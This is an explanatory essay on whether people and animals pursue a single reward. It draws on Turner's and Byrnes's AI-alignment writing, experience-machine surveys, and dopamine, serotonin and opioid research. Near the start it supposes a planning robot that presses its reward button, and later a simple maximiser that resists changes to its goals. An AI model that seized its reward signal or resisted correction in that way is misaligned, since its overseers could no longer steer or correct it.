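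### Whether planners aim at reward

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods. A model-free learner repeats what has worked before, whereas a model-based learner predicts what each action would lead to and picks the one with the best predicted result. A critic who had researched dopamine replied that people are model-based, at least when they make important decisions, so Turner's claim doesn't cover them. A robot that predicts the reward from every plan and picks the plan with the highest will press the button as soon as it works out what the button does, even if it has never pressed one.

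But planners can differ in what they predict. Another robot might have learned to give high scores to imagined scenes with clean floors. When it imagines pressing the button, it pictures litter on the floor and gives the plan a low score. It plans as carefully as the first robot, but it doesn't aim at reward. So evidence that people plan doesn't show that they plan for reward.

The critic believed that people do aim at reward but are bad at it, because they imagine a few vivid consequences of an action and roughly average the rewards they expect. Someone who turns down a lifetime of artificial pleasure may do so because she vividly imagines her family's grief. On this account, better reasoners should pursue reward more consistently. Another contributor doubted this, because many very rational people give up reward for what they hold most dear. He also pointed out that anyone trying to maximize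 lifetime pleasure must often give up pleasure today for a distant future self. Someone who can do that can care about something besides her present pleasure, and she might use that ability to serve a cause instead.

Turner concedes that some people value reward for its own sake. He also thinks that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the reward, which he isn't sure of, then by his definition most people are reward optimisers about pizza. This example doesn't show whether they would make the same choice about their friends or their work.

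### Values learned from other people

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) offers an account of what people want if they don't mainly want reward, though its author calls it speculative and almost certainly wrong in many respects. Food, water and shelter bring strong rewards, so people learn to pursue them effectively. Once someone has enough of these, strong rewards become rare, but she still has to decide what to do. According to the essay, she then asks what she *should* do, and answers with ideas she has picked up from the people around her. These ideas get some of their appeal by association. If everyone she knows mentions a policy she likes together with one she has never considered, she will tend to like the second policy too, even if the two are logically unrelated.

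This account helps explain why the monk and the soldier live differently, which set points do not. Both scored the same once they had enough food and warmth, but they may have absorbed very different ideas about how to live.

The essay also denies that people maximise a utility function. It observes that they often don't know what they want out of life, hold values that conflict or vary with the situation, act against the values they profess, and change their values after a conversation or a book. Some of these observations are weak evidence. A person can have a utility function without knowing what she wants. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* suggests that reward is evidence from which people learn about their values. If so, we should expect them to be somewhat uncertain about those values. Someone who praises exercise but never does any may simply prefer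 not to exercise. Values that vary with the situation are stronger evidence against a utility function, because one that accommodates them all predicts less.

The essay's most disputed claim is that people seldom optimise strongly for anything beyond their basic needs. One reader gave startup founders, professional athletes and people looking for a partner as counterexamples. The author answered that the claim was about how the brain works, and that people mostly rely on habits that have worked before because searching for the best action each time takes too much computation. In the author's view, even very driven people are much closer to the average person than to a true maximiser. The reader replied that a chess grandmaster who can beat you will do so whether she relies on search or on habit.

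The reader is right that the grandmaster chooses moves to maximise her chance of winning, but we can't infer from this how she ranks chess against her marriage. The founders pursue companies and the athletes pursue medals, which supports Turner's view at least as well as the view that people pursue reward.

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, says he thinks simple models of agents fail to describe people because they leave out a kind of reward he calls Approval Reward. It is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other. Each gets a reward if the other seems pleased and a penalty if the other seems upset. The effect extends to times when a person only imagines what others would think, so Byrnes believes it may occur thousands of times a day.

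One of Byrnes's examples is an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she plans to be a doctor in 15 years. Discounted reward can't easily explain this. If the discount factor γ were 0.9 per month, a reward 15 years away would count for about six billionths of its value, and she has never been a doctor, so she can't have learned from experience that it is rewarding. Byrnes thinks her reward comes now, from pride in a plan that her friends and heroes would admire. Similarly, someone who saves for a car enjoys telling her friends about it, or imagining doing so, long before she can drive it.

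Approval Reward might also explain why people want things they wish they didn't want. A simple maximiser that wants sweets also wants to go on wanting them, because wanting them helps it get them. A person may want sweets but wish she didn't, because she would be prouder of different desires. Byrnes thinks this happens because Approval Reward responds to her thoughts as well as her actions. For the same reason, people usually accept that their goals will change over the years. A simple maximiser would resist the change, because its future self would stop pursuing its present goals.

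Byrnes supports this mostly with everyday examples, and the brain circuit he proposes is hypothetical. The explanation can also fit almost any behavior, since we can nearly always think of somebody who would have approved of it. It would be more convincing if it predicted who behaves differently. Byrnes says that sociopaths, some of whom may lack Approval Reward, are in some ways more like the simple models. If he is right, reward strongly influences the student's choices, but her goal is still to become a doctor.

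### The experience machine

We can test whether people want reward itself by offering it without the things that usually bring it. In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank. He asked whether you would plug in for life. He expected most people to refuse, and concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Philosophers have mainly used the example against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good for a person in itself. It is also relevant to reward, although the pleasure the machine provides may not be the same as the signal that drives learning.

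Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 preferred reality. In a later survey by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, which described the scenario more briefly, 71% refused the machine. But many people refused for reasons Nozick had asked them to ignore. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of those who refused in Weijers's survey rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Others mentioned their responsibilities to other people.

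People may also refuse because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario in a 2010 study of 72 American students. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's account, a stranger comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you want to be unplugged. When students were told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco, 50% still did. The encyclopedia reports that only 13% chose reality in the reversed scenario but doesn't mention the prison, so its readers may overestimate people's attachment to the status quo.

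The Monaco result is better evidence of attachment. Life there is both real and luxurious, so students who valued either reality or pleasure would seem to have a reason to leave, yet half stayed. However, in the scenario as quoted in *a response to experience machine* (2022), any unpleasantness in the machine was leading to greater pleasure, so some students may have stayed for the pleasure. They would also have lost everyone they knew by leaving. A critic named Smith showed in 2011 that this difference from Nozick's scenario may make status quo bias look stronger than it is. When Smith tested a similar reversed scenario on a more varied group in two countries, 71% stayed, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students in the corresponding version.

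Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences were in the machine. Respondents had to ignore the effects on his family and choose what would be best for Boris himself. Cosker-Rowland (2017) repeated the survey in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, but specified that Boris would be equally happy either way.

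| Survey | Choice | People | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter Nozick's machine yourself | 79 | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to prison | 24 | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine or go to Monaco | Part of the same 72 | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | 77 | 55% |
| Cosker-Rowland | Boris, equally happy in both | 81 | 10% |

The figure of 77 comes from Weijers's notes. Cosker-Rowland gives 82, but the exact share was 54.5%, which matches 42 out of 77 but no whole number out of 82.

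Status quo bias alone doesn't explain the rise from 16% to 55%. In an earlier survey by Weijers, 45 of 93 people thought Boris should accept a place in the machine when someone offered him one, compared with 75 of 124 when he had already lived half his life in one. Changing his starting point raised the share by only 12 percentage points, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Much of the remaining rise may come from choosing for a stranger. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* mentions people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it.

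Cosker-Rowland's respondents couldn't answer that both lives were equally good. The encyclopedia calls this a serious mistake, but it probably had little effect on the result. People who thought the lives equally good would presumably have split about evenly between them, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality required no sacrifice in this version, so even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should choose it in case she is wrong. So the result suggests that people give reality some weight, but the weight could be tiny.

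Cosker-Rowland told respondents to ignore Boris's family, and 90% still chose reality. So imagining their families' grief can't be the only reason people refuse the machine, unless the respondents were unable to ignore that grief.

### What refusing the machine implies about utility

Suppose the woman from the kiosk gets 6 units of pleasure from her ordinary life and would get 10 from the machine. If her utility were only felt pleasure, she would plug in. But if she also gives 5 units to living in contact with reality, her ordinary life is worth 11, so she refuses. If her only alternative were prison, with 1 unit of pleasure, life outside the machine would be worth 6 and she would plug in. If the machine offered the same pleasure as her ordinary life, she would choose reality. A single utility function produces all three choices. Refusing the machine therefore counts against equating her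 utility with felt reward, but it doesn't show that she has no utility function.

Refusal alone also can't show that she cares about reality. If she valued keeping her present life at 5 units and reality at none, she would still refuse, by 11 to 10. The reversed scenarios distinguish these explanations, because someone who cares about keeping her present life would want to stay in the machine if she were already there. But she would then rank the same two lives differently depending on where she started, so her utility function has to include her starting point. With this modest addition, we can still make predictions, such as that she would leave for a sufficiently pleasant life elsewhere.

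Neither explanation makes pleasure her only goal. De Brigard (2025) suggests in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* that status quo bias and aversion to risk influence these choices. A hedonist can reply that attachment to the status quo is a mistake, and that the person choosing really wants pleasure but pursues it badly. This reply would need evidence that people change their minds once they recognise the mistake. Philosophers ought to be good at recognising it, but the encyclopedia reports that they were only slightly more consistent than other people across different versions of the machine.

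The philosopher Matthew Silverstein defended hedonism by arguing that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in contact with reality, so a refusal to enter the experience machine may itself come from a history of seeking pleasure. That may be true, but it is close to Turner's view of reward. A woman may value her friends because their company has been rewarding, and still want her friends rather than a perfect imitation of them.

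## Whether the brain has a single reward signal

If people pursued a single reward, we might expect to find a signal for it in the brain. The leading candidate has long been dopamine, which a small group of nerve cells in the midbrain releases across much of the forebrain. Popular accounts call it the pleasure chemical. *Orquestic regulation of neurotransmitters on reward-seeking behavior* (Arias-Carrión, Caraza-Santiago and colleagues, 2014) calls this view too simplistic, because animals often receive rewards without any rise in dopamine activity.

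The standard account is that dopamine neurons signal a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Schultz (2010), in *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk*, reviews recordings from single neurons in awake monkeys. Between 75% and 80% of midbrain dopamine neurons fire a burst within a tenth of a second when food or juice arrives unexpectedly. They don't respond to a reward that the monkey fully expected, and they fire less than usual when a reward is smaller than expected.

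Suppose the woman from the kiosk finds a new stall whose drinks are worth 10 to her. She expects nothing on her first visit, and after each visit her expectation moves halfway towards what she got. On the fifth visit, the stall is shut.

| Visit | Reward expected | Reward received | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 |
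| 5 | 9.4 | 0 | −9.4 |

As an animal learns, the dopamine response moves from the reward to whatever predicts it. If a bell rings just before a monkey gets juice, the error at each moment is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward arriving at that moment and V is the return the monkey expects from its situation. Let the juice be worth 10 and γ be 1. Once the monkey knows what the bell means, an unexpected ring raises V from 0 to 10, which gives an error of 10. The juice then gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. If no juice comes, the error is −10 at the moment when it was due. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports that the connections between dopamine neurons and part of the striatum, the main region they supply, perform a calculation very close to this one. Researchers still disagree about how much of an animal's learning it explains.

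In one of the strictest tests that Schultz describes, a light already predicts juice perfectly when experimenters begin showing a picture alongside it. The monkey learns nothing about the picture, because the juice is no surprise. When it later sees the picture alone, its dopamine neurons don't react if no juice follows, but they fire if juice does. The neurons therefore respond to the difference between what the monkey gets and what it expected, not to the juice itself.

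### Why nobody could sensibly maximise prediction errors

A prediction error corrects an agent's expectations, and the agent then uses those expectations to choose. Maximizing the errors themselves would be a very odd goal. In the stall example, each error moves the woman's expectation by half the error's size, so her errors add up to twice the overall change in her expectation. If she bought a drink every day for thirty years, the drinks would be worth more than 100,000 in all, but the errors would never total more than 20. The errors would total almost as much for someone who found the stall a month before she died. In this simple model, all lives that begin and end with the same expectations have the same sum of errors, which makes that sum close to a trivial objective.

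Schultz suggests that the error signal may explain why unchanging rewards lose their stimulating influence and "why we always need more reward". This may be a good explanation of why people get used to things, but it doesn't follow that a person has no best state to be in. If the best possible life were predictable, it would still be the best even though dopamine neurons would stop responding to its rewards.

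The formula is relevant to the number of rewards because r is a single number. Some of Schultz's results suggest that the neurons also use a single number. Their response to a cue depends on the expected reward, so a small amount of juice that is certain and a larger amount that is unlikely can produce the same response. A delay reduces the response just as a smaller amount would. However, these experiments mostly varied the size, odds and timing of one kind of reward. They show that a monkey's brain can compare a little juice now with a lot of juice later on one scale, but they don't show that it uses the same scale for juice and company. Psychologists have reported that an expected reward of one kind can block learning about another kind, which is better evidence of a shared scale.

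### Responses that adapt to the rewards on offer

In another of the experiments that Schultz describes, monkeys saw pictures, each of which predicted two equally likely amounts of juice. The larger amount in each pair produced the same response, although the amounts differed as much as tenfold from one picture to another. The response matched

(reward received − reward expected) / standard deviation,

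where the standard deviation measures how widely the possible rewards are spread. Suppose one picture predicts either 0 or 2 drops of juice. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so getting 2 drops gives a response of (2 − 1)/1 = 1. If another picture predicts 0 or 20 drops, getting 20 gives (20 − 10)/10, which is also 1. There is some evidence of similar scaling in people. Diederen, Ziauddeen and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine Modulates Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum*, investigated it by scanning volunteers who had taken either a drug that acts on dopamine or a placebo.

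A burst of a given size therefore has no fixed value. This undermines any attempt to infer a limit on utility from the limit on how fast a nerve cell can fire, as one side did in the forum argument about dopamine. The cell can respond to 20 drops in one setting as it responds to 2 in another, and perhaps to 200 in a third. If the same formula held for long odds, the size of the prize would cancel out. The response to winning a prize that had probability p, where the alternative was nothing, would be √((1 − p)/p), which is 1 for an even chance and about 10 for a 1% chance. A ceiling on firing would then limit how well the neurons could distinguish very unlikely wins from extremely unlikely ones, but not how much a win could be worth.

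To prefer 20 drops to 2, the brain has to store the scale somewhere. Dopamine neurons signal some of this information earlier, when the monkey sees the picture, because they generally respond more to cues that predict more juice. Whatever stores the scale may also have a limit, so adaptive coding doesn't show that utility is unbounded either.

A neuron's firing rate also can't fall below zero. Schultz notes that this leaves less room for firing to fall after a disappointment than to rise after a pleasant surprise, and that one has to measure how long the pause lasts as well as how far the firing falls. If we took firing rates as utilities, we might conclude that losing a house was only slightly worse than losing a biscuit. The small difference would reflect the limit on firing, so we couldn't use it to infer how the owner ranks the two losses.

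### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The classical theory assumes that dopamine neurons all broadcast roughly the same error. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* (2019) described the error response as rather stereotyped, differing between neurons in only one number, and contrasted it with the great variety of dopamine activity during movement. Since then, researchers have found more variation in the errors. This could mean that the brain has several rewards, or that it has one reward and encodes it in parts.

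*A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings of dopamine neurons in mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. Some neurons switched from firing below their usual rate to firing above it between the two smallest amounts, and others between the two largest. If every neuron compared the liquid with the same average, they should all switch at about the same amount. When a mouse received 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired above their usual rate and 10 below it. Among 16 neurons in a single mouse, 6 fired above it and 5 below, so differences between mice can't fully explain the variation.

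In a second task, the mice smelled odours that signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a drink. Of 31 neurons, 10 were significantly optimistic, responding to the 50% odour more as they did to the 90% one, and 9 were significantly pessimistic. If the neurons had all been alike, about 3 would have passed the statistical test by chance.

Dabney and colleagues propose that neurons differ in how much weight they give to good and bad surprises. Suppose a cue leads equally often to a reward of 0 or 10. If good and bad surprises count equally, the prediction settles at the average of 5. It settles at 6.7 if good surprises count double, since 2 × (10 − 6.7) roughly equals 6.7, and at 3.3 if bad surprises count double. A drink worth 5 is then a bad surprise relative to 6.7 and a good one relative to 3.3. As this explanation implies, neurons that responded more steeply to good surprises also needed more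 liquid before they switched to firing more. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates.

All these neurons predict amounts of the same liquid, so the results don't show that mice have several rewards. Together, the predictions describe how likely each amount is. One can still calculate the average from them, but they also contain information that the average leaves out. The cautious person whose utility was the square root of her total would need this information to tell a guaranteed 5 from an even chance of 0 or 10, since both average 5. An animal could also use it to rank options by their worst result, which no expected-utility function does. Dabney and colleagues' results are compatible with either rule.

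### Errors about features of a situation

Hamidi and Deacon count some of the variation among dopamine neurons against the single-reward model. They cite evidence from mice that individual neurons carry errors about particular features of a situation. The mice ran along a virtual corridor while towers appeared briefly on the left and right, and earned a reward by turning towards the side that had shown more towers. Researchers imaged 303 dopamine neurons during this task. During the run, some neurons responded to the mouse's position, others to its angle of view and others to towers on one side. The neurons responded much more uniformly to the reward.

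The model that explains this pattern divides the expected reward among the features. Suppose a mouse expects 6 units of reward, 2 from its position in the corridor and 4 from the number of towers it has seen. The reward turns out to be 10, and the model splits it equally between two neurons. One neuron has an error of 5 − 2 = 3 and the other has an error of 5 − 4 = 1. The total error is 4, the same as the classical error of 10 − 6.

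This result gives Hamidi and Deacon little support. The model starts from a single reward, and its separate errors add up to the ordinary error. The features are therefore reasons for expecting reward, not different rewards. For example, a person might expect a good dinner partly because of the restaurant and partly because of the company, and be wrong about each by a different amount.

*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) describes a dopamine signal specific to what an animal sees, which is consistent with this model. But the signal may instead come from the superior colliculus, a separate visual centre, so the finding doesn't confirm the wiring the model proposes.

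### Several time horizons

Neurons differ in how they treat delay, which raises a harder problem for the single-utility model. Schultz and his colleagues measured how much value juice lost when monkeys had to wait for it. Judging by the monkeys' choices, juice after 4, 8 and 16 seconds was worth about 25%, 50% and 75% less than juice after 2 seconds. The monkeys were therefore less impatient about long delays than a fixed discount factor implies. If juice kept losing a quarter of its value every 2 seconds, it would be worth 58% less by 8 seconds and 87% less by 16.

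In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) recorded dopamine neurons in mice performing two tasks and found that different neurons discounted future rewards at different rates. A neuron that discounted steeply in one task tended to do so in the other, which suggests that the discount rate is a property of the cell. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (2024) reports a related pattern in rats, whose dopamine signals had the longest time horizon in the lower part of the striatum and the shortest in its upper, outer part.

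When a brain averages several fixed discount rates, the overall rate changes with the length of the delay. Suppose half of the woman's neurons multiply a reward's value by 0.9 for each hour of delay, and half by 0.5. On average, a reward keeps 70% of its value after one hour, 53% after two and 43% after three. If she can have a snack worth 6 now or a meal worth 8 in an hour, the meal is worth 8 × 0.7 = 5.6, so she takes the snack. If the snack is two hours away and the meal three, the snack is worth 3.2 and the meal 3.4. She therefore plans to wait for the meal, but two hours later she will change her mind and take the snack.

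The earlier example of pain relief and a meal showed the same kind of reversal, with two rewards that had different discount rates. Here the reversal occurs even if food is the only thing the woman wants. She still has a utility function each time she chooses, but it ranks the snack and the meal differently as they get closer. This is a difficulty for a model that gives her one unchanging utility function.

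*A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons* (2025), whose first author is Margarida Sousa, reports recordings from 43 identified dopamine neurons in six mice. Champalimaud Foundation (2025), the institute where Sousa worked, describes the neurons as encoding a map of possible rewards across time and size. In her thesis, Sousa (2024) presents a model that learns the probability of each combination, such as a small reward soon or a large one later. An animal with such a map could change its plans without relearning everything. For example, if it suddenly needed food within the hour, it could ignore later rewards. However, the map has only two dimensions, time and size, and neither is a separate kind of reward.

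### Separate signals for food and water

The best evidence that the brain has several reward signals comes from experiments that use more than one kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues, whose model learns about each kind separately, found that some dopamine neurons carry errors mainly about one kind. They also discuss an experiment in which researchers infused food or water directly into animals' stomachs. Food and water raised the background firing of different groups of dopamine neurons, and a neuron's response to food was unrelated to its response to water.

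This is much closer to what Vamplew and his colleagues meant by a vector reward. An animal with these neurons keeps food and water as separate items on the list, like the agent that remembered how much of each it could get from juice and stew. But it isn't clear that slow changes in background firing work as rewards. In the stomach-tube experiments, thirsty animals did not learn to peck a key for water that bypassed their mouths. Separate signals also don't rule out a single value, since Millidge and colleagues' own model combines the two according to the body's needs.

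Hamidi and Deacon also cite a 2025 article by Weber and colleagues for the idea that several independent reward pathways lead from the body's internal senses to the dopamine system. These pathways might, for instance, signal sugar in the gut separately from salt. But Hamidi and Deacon place them upstream of dopamine, so they could be independent there and still converge later. To show that the rewards remain separate, researchers would have to follow the signals past the point where they affect dopamine neurons, preferably as far as the animal's choices.

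Other dopamine responses don't concern the amount of reward. Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats expected. Dopamine neurons fired more when the rats got extra drops, and also when only the flavour changed. A rat that expected banana and got chocolate received the same amount, so the response seems to signal that its prediction was wrong. Such a signal would help the rat keep track of which food is where, which is useful if it later tires of one of them, but it doesn't indicate which flavour is better, because it rises whenever the flavour changes.

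### Serotonin

Serotonin has been much harder to interpret than dopamine. In people, about 160,000 cells in the dorsal raphe, a cluster in the midbrain, supply most of the forebrain's serotonin. An influential theory held that serotonin opposes dopamine, with serotonin handling punishment and dopamine handling reward. *An Update on the Role of Serotonin and its Interplay with Dopamine* (Fischer and Ullsperger, 2017) found the evidence inconsistent. Raising or lowering serotonin sometimes changed how people and animals responded to punishment, sometimes to reward, and sometimes to both.

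Fischer and Ullsperger thought recordings from mice could help explain this. Dopamine neurons signalled prediction errors as positive or negative, firing more when things went better than expected and less when they went worse. Serotonin neurons mostly signalled the size of the surprise. If a mouse expects a reward of 4 and gets 10, both errors are 6. If it expects 10 and gets 4, the dopamine error is −6 but the serotonin error is still 6.

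A signal of this second kind cannot be another reward, since it is the same for a windfall and a loss of equal size. It might instead set how much the brain learns from what has just happened. Serotonin neurons were also slower to adjust when a good cue turned bad, so their activity stayed high for a while after dopamine had fallen. Fischer and Ullsperger suggest that this delay may have made serotonin look like an opponent of dopamine.

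They also concluded from the effects of drugs that dopamine and serotonin together produce intense euphoria, while neither does so alone. That would fit a joint signal. More recent work again suggests that the two systems oppose each other, at least in one part of the brain. Daniel Cardozo Pinto and colleagues bred mice in which they could record and control both systems at once. In the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, rewards raised dopamine and lowered serotonin. Weakening either response had a modest effect on learning, but weakening both disrupted it badly. When the researchers imitated both responses together, the mice found this more reinforcing than either alone.

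These results fit a brain in which the two chemical signals have opposite effects on a single quantity, much as an accelerator and a brake both affect a car's speed. That quantity seems to be how strongly the mouse will tend to repeat what it has just done.

Neurons in the raphe may also carry a signal closer to reward itself. *The role of the dorsal raphé nucleus in reward-seeking behavior* (2013) compares them with dopamine neurons in a task that rewarded eye movements with larger or smaller amounts. Raphe neurons tracked the value of each reward whether or not the animal expected it, some responding more strongly to larger rewards and others to smaller ones. Dopamine neurons responded to the reward only when its size was unexpected. The brain needs some measure of the reward it has received to calculate a prediction error, so finding both signals does not imply that there are two rewards.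 However, many raphe cells don't release serotonin, and the recordings could not establish which of the recorded cells did. In 2025, Emerson Harkin and colleagues proposed instead that serotonin neurons track the total future reward an animal can expect from its present situation.

### Opioids, wanting and liking

The brain's own opioids present a different problem for the idea of a single reward signal. Kent Berridge, who carried out the salt experiment described earlier, distinguishes *wanting* a reward (being drawn to pursue it) from *liking* it (enjoying it). Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped seeking or eating food, but they still licked their lips when they tasted sugar. Injecting opioids into a small area of the nucleus accumbens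 made rats lick their lips more. Berridge concludes that dopamine drives wanting and that opioids contribute to liking.

*Putting desire on a budget* (2012) explains that on the prediction-error account of learning, dopamine changes the value an animal attaches to things, whereas on Berridge's account it changes how strongly already learned values affect behaviour. The review's theory includes both effects, which are not hard to reconcile, since dopamine could produce one quickly and the other slowly.

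If Berridge is right, wanting and liking can rank the same options differently. Suppose the bright sign on the kiosk makes the woman want a cold drink with a strength of 8, while she wants dinner with a strength of 5. She would enjoy the drink at 3 and the dinner at 7, but she buys the drink. Utility functions fitted to her choices and to her pleasure would each be a single scale with a clear best option, but the first would rank the drink highest and the second would rank dinner highest. In addiction, the extreme case, someone may want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before.

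The critics have a better argument here than counting chemicals, because "the best reward" can be ambiguous even for a rat whose only reward is sugar. But they would need further evidence to show that the two scales ever leave a person with no best option, since her behaviour might follow wanting alone.

The two systems also affect each other. Arias-Carrión and colleagues note that opiates such as heroin cause the release of dopamine, and that animals take less heroin when researchers block opioid receptors in the nucleus accumbens or in the region where the dopamine neurons originate. They add that opioids also have rewarding effects of their own. An opiate can therefore increase both wanting and liking, so we can't match each chemical to only one of them.

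### What the number of chemicals can establish

Vamplew and his colleagues argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no brain chemical could plausibly be a universal reward signal. Dopamine doesn't qualify because it signals errors, and an expected reward doesn't release it. They accept that serotonin and oxytocin, a hormone important in attachment, matter for pleasure and motivation, but they think neither is involved in everything an animal pursues.

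They are probably right that there is no universal reward chemical. Dopamine is the only plausible candidate, and it has the wrong properties. But the argument about errors doesn't support their larger conclusion. An error is the difference between a quantity and a prediction of it, so a uniform dopamine error would suggest that the brain has some single measure of reward to compare with its predictions. The evidence that food and water affect different dopamine neurons supports their case much better.

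They also say that even if someone discovered a single signal behind all an animal's goals, the single-reward view would not follow, because evolution would have shaped that signal to serve many objectives. This may be true, but if one chemical is compatible with many objectives, then the existence of many chemicals isn't much of a reason to believe in many objectives. Their argument has to rest on how the brain uses its signals rather than on its chemistry.

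Several chemicals can contribute to a single reward signal. Arias-Carrión and colleagues list opioids, glutamate, serotonin, histamine and half a dozen others that affect reward by acting on the same dopamine pathway. Some researchers have proposed that a single system puts all rewards on a common scale, because animals cannot pursue everything at once and must choose between rewards. But the dopamine pathway is not the only route to reward. Cocaine normally acts on dopamine by blocking the molecule that clears it away, yet mice bred without this molecule can still become addicted to cocaine, possibly because the drug also affects serotonin and noradrenaline.

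Dopamine alone can also carry several signals. In the experiments on awake animals that Schultz reviews, unpleasant events such as puffs of air excited between 11% and 29% of dopamine neurons. According to Fischer and Ullsperger, the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum respond to reward but not to novelty or unpleasant events, while others respond to both and seem to supply regions further back. Vamplew and his colleagues cite a model by Steven Byrnes in which dopamine carries three kinds of error, only some of which involve anything we would call a reward. The first concerns basic goals, the second concerns movements, and the third shows a circuit what its output should have been.

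Even a single neuron can release more than one chemical signal. Some serotonin neurons also release glutamate. One team found that mice would work to have a group of these neurons stimulated, but the effect depended mostly on the glutamate. Other teams that targeted serotonin neurons in slightly different ways found no rewarding effect.

Vamplew and his colleagues come closest to the real issue when they discuss a common currency for different rewards. They accept that part of the prefrontal cortex may represent one, but object that its exchange rates keep changing, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. The brain could still compute a total with changing rates, just as someone with dollars and yen can work out what she has in pounds on any given day. The objection would be much stronger if the brain had no exchange rate at all for some pairs of rewards.

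Whether the brain combines its reward signals depends partly on its wiring. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) contrasts two ways of training a pair of pathways in the striatum. One pathway learns mainly from good surprises and the other from bad ones. The brain might add their values together and calculate a single prediction error that trains both, or it might calculate a separate error for each. Food and water could be handled in either way too. If they shared one error, an unexpected drink could offset a disappointing meal, whereas with separate errors the animal would learn that the drink was better than expected and the meal was worse.

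Even if an animal learned about food and water separately, it could walk in only one direction at a time. It might add up the values of food and water before choosing a direction, or the two systems might inhibit each other until one suppresses the other. The second arrangement needs no common scale, but it could produce the same choices as the first if the strength of each system depended in a regular way on how much food or water was available. To find out whether it does, we would have to vary the amounts and see which way the animal goes, because knowing which chemicals are involved wouldn't tell us.

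## How people and animals trade one reward for another

An animal with several needs has to divide its time between them. *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act* (Hernandez, Breton and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a rodent that can't suckle her young while she forages for the food and water she needs to make milk. Many researchers conclude that a brain must put different kinds of reward on a single scale, or common currency, before it can choose between them.

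Spurrett (2014) points out that some people who talk about a common currency mean only that an animal's choices follow a single ranking, while others mean that something in its brain represents value and helps to cause the choices. But choices can follow a ranking even if nothing in the brain represents value. Giant sea slugs, for example, eat almost any animal matter they run into, including other slugs' eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them because laying releases a hormone that stops the mouth from moving. The slug behaves as though it valued its offspring more than a meal, without comparing the two.

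Because an animal can do only one thing at a time, something must settle what it does, but that need not be a common currency. The case for a common currency is stronger when there are many rewards. In *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, Sripada (2026) calls this the "How else?" argument. Without a common scale, a brain might need a separate rule for each pair of rewards. Ten rewards make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. On a common scale, a hundred rewards need only a hundred values, and if one food stops being nourishing, the brain has to change one value instead of 99 rules. This efficiency doesn't show that brains use a common scale, and Sripada agrees that the question is empirical and that the answer could differ from one kind of choice to another.

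### Brain stimulation against food

Some of the oldest evidence comes from rats like Olds and Milner's, which pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. *From Reward to Anhedonia-Dopamine Function in the Global Mental Health Context* (Dresp-Langley, 2023) describes rats that pressed up to 2,000 times an hour until they were exhausted, and that became less interested in food and sleep. In 1965, Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved.

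These rats put stimulation ahead of food, but that doesn't show that they compared the two on a common scale. The current might have overridden hunger much as the slug's hormone overrides feeding. To tell these possibilities apart, an experimenter has to vary the amounts and offer rewards in combination.

In the 1990s, Kent Conover and Peter Shizgal studied how rats choose between electrical stimulation and a sugar solution delivered straight into their mouths. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues, 2020) reports that the rats could tell which reward was larger and valued both together more than either alone. Spurrett adds that the value of a combination was roughly the sum of its parts. Suppose weak stimulation is worth 3 to a rat, sugar 4 and strong stimulation 6. The rat chooses strong stimulation over sugar, but it chooses sugar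 with weak stimulation, worth 7, over strong stimulation alone. To predict that last choice, we need to know how much each reward is worth to the rat, not just how it ranks the three.

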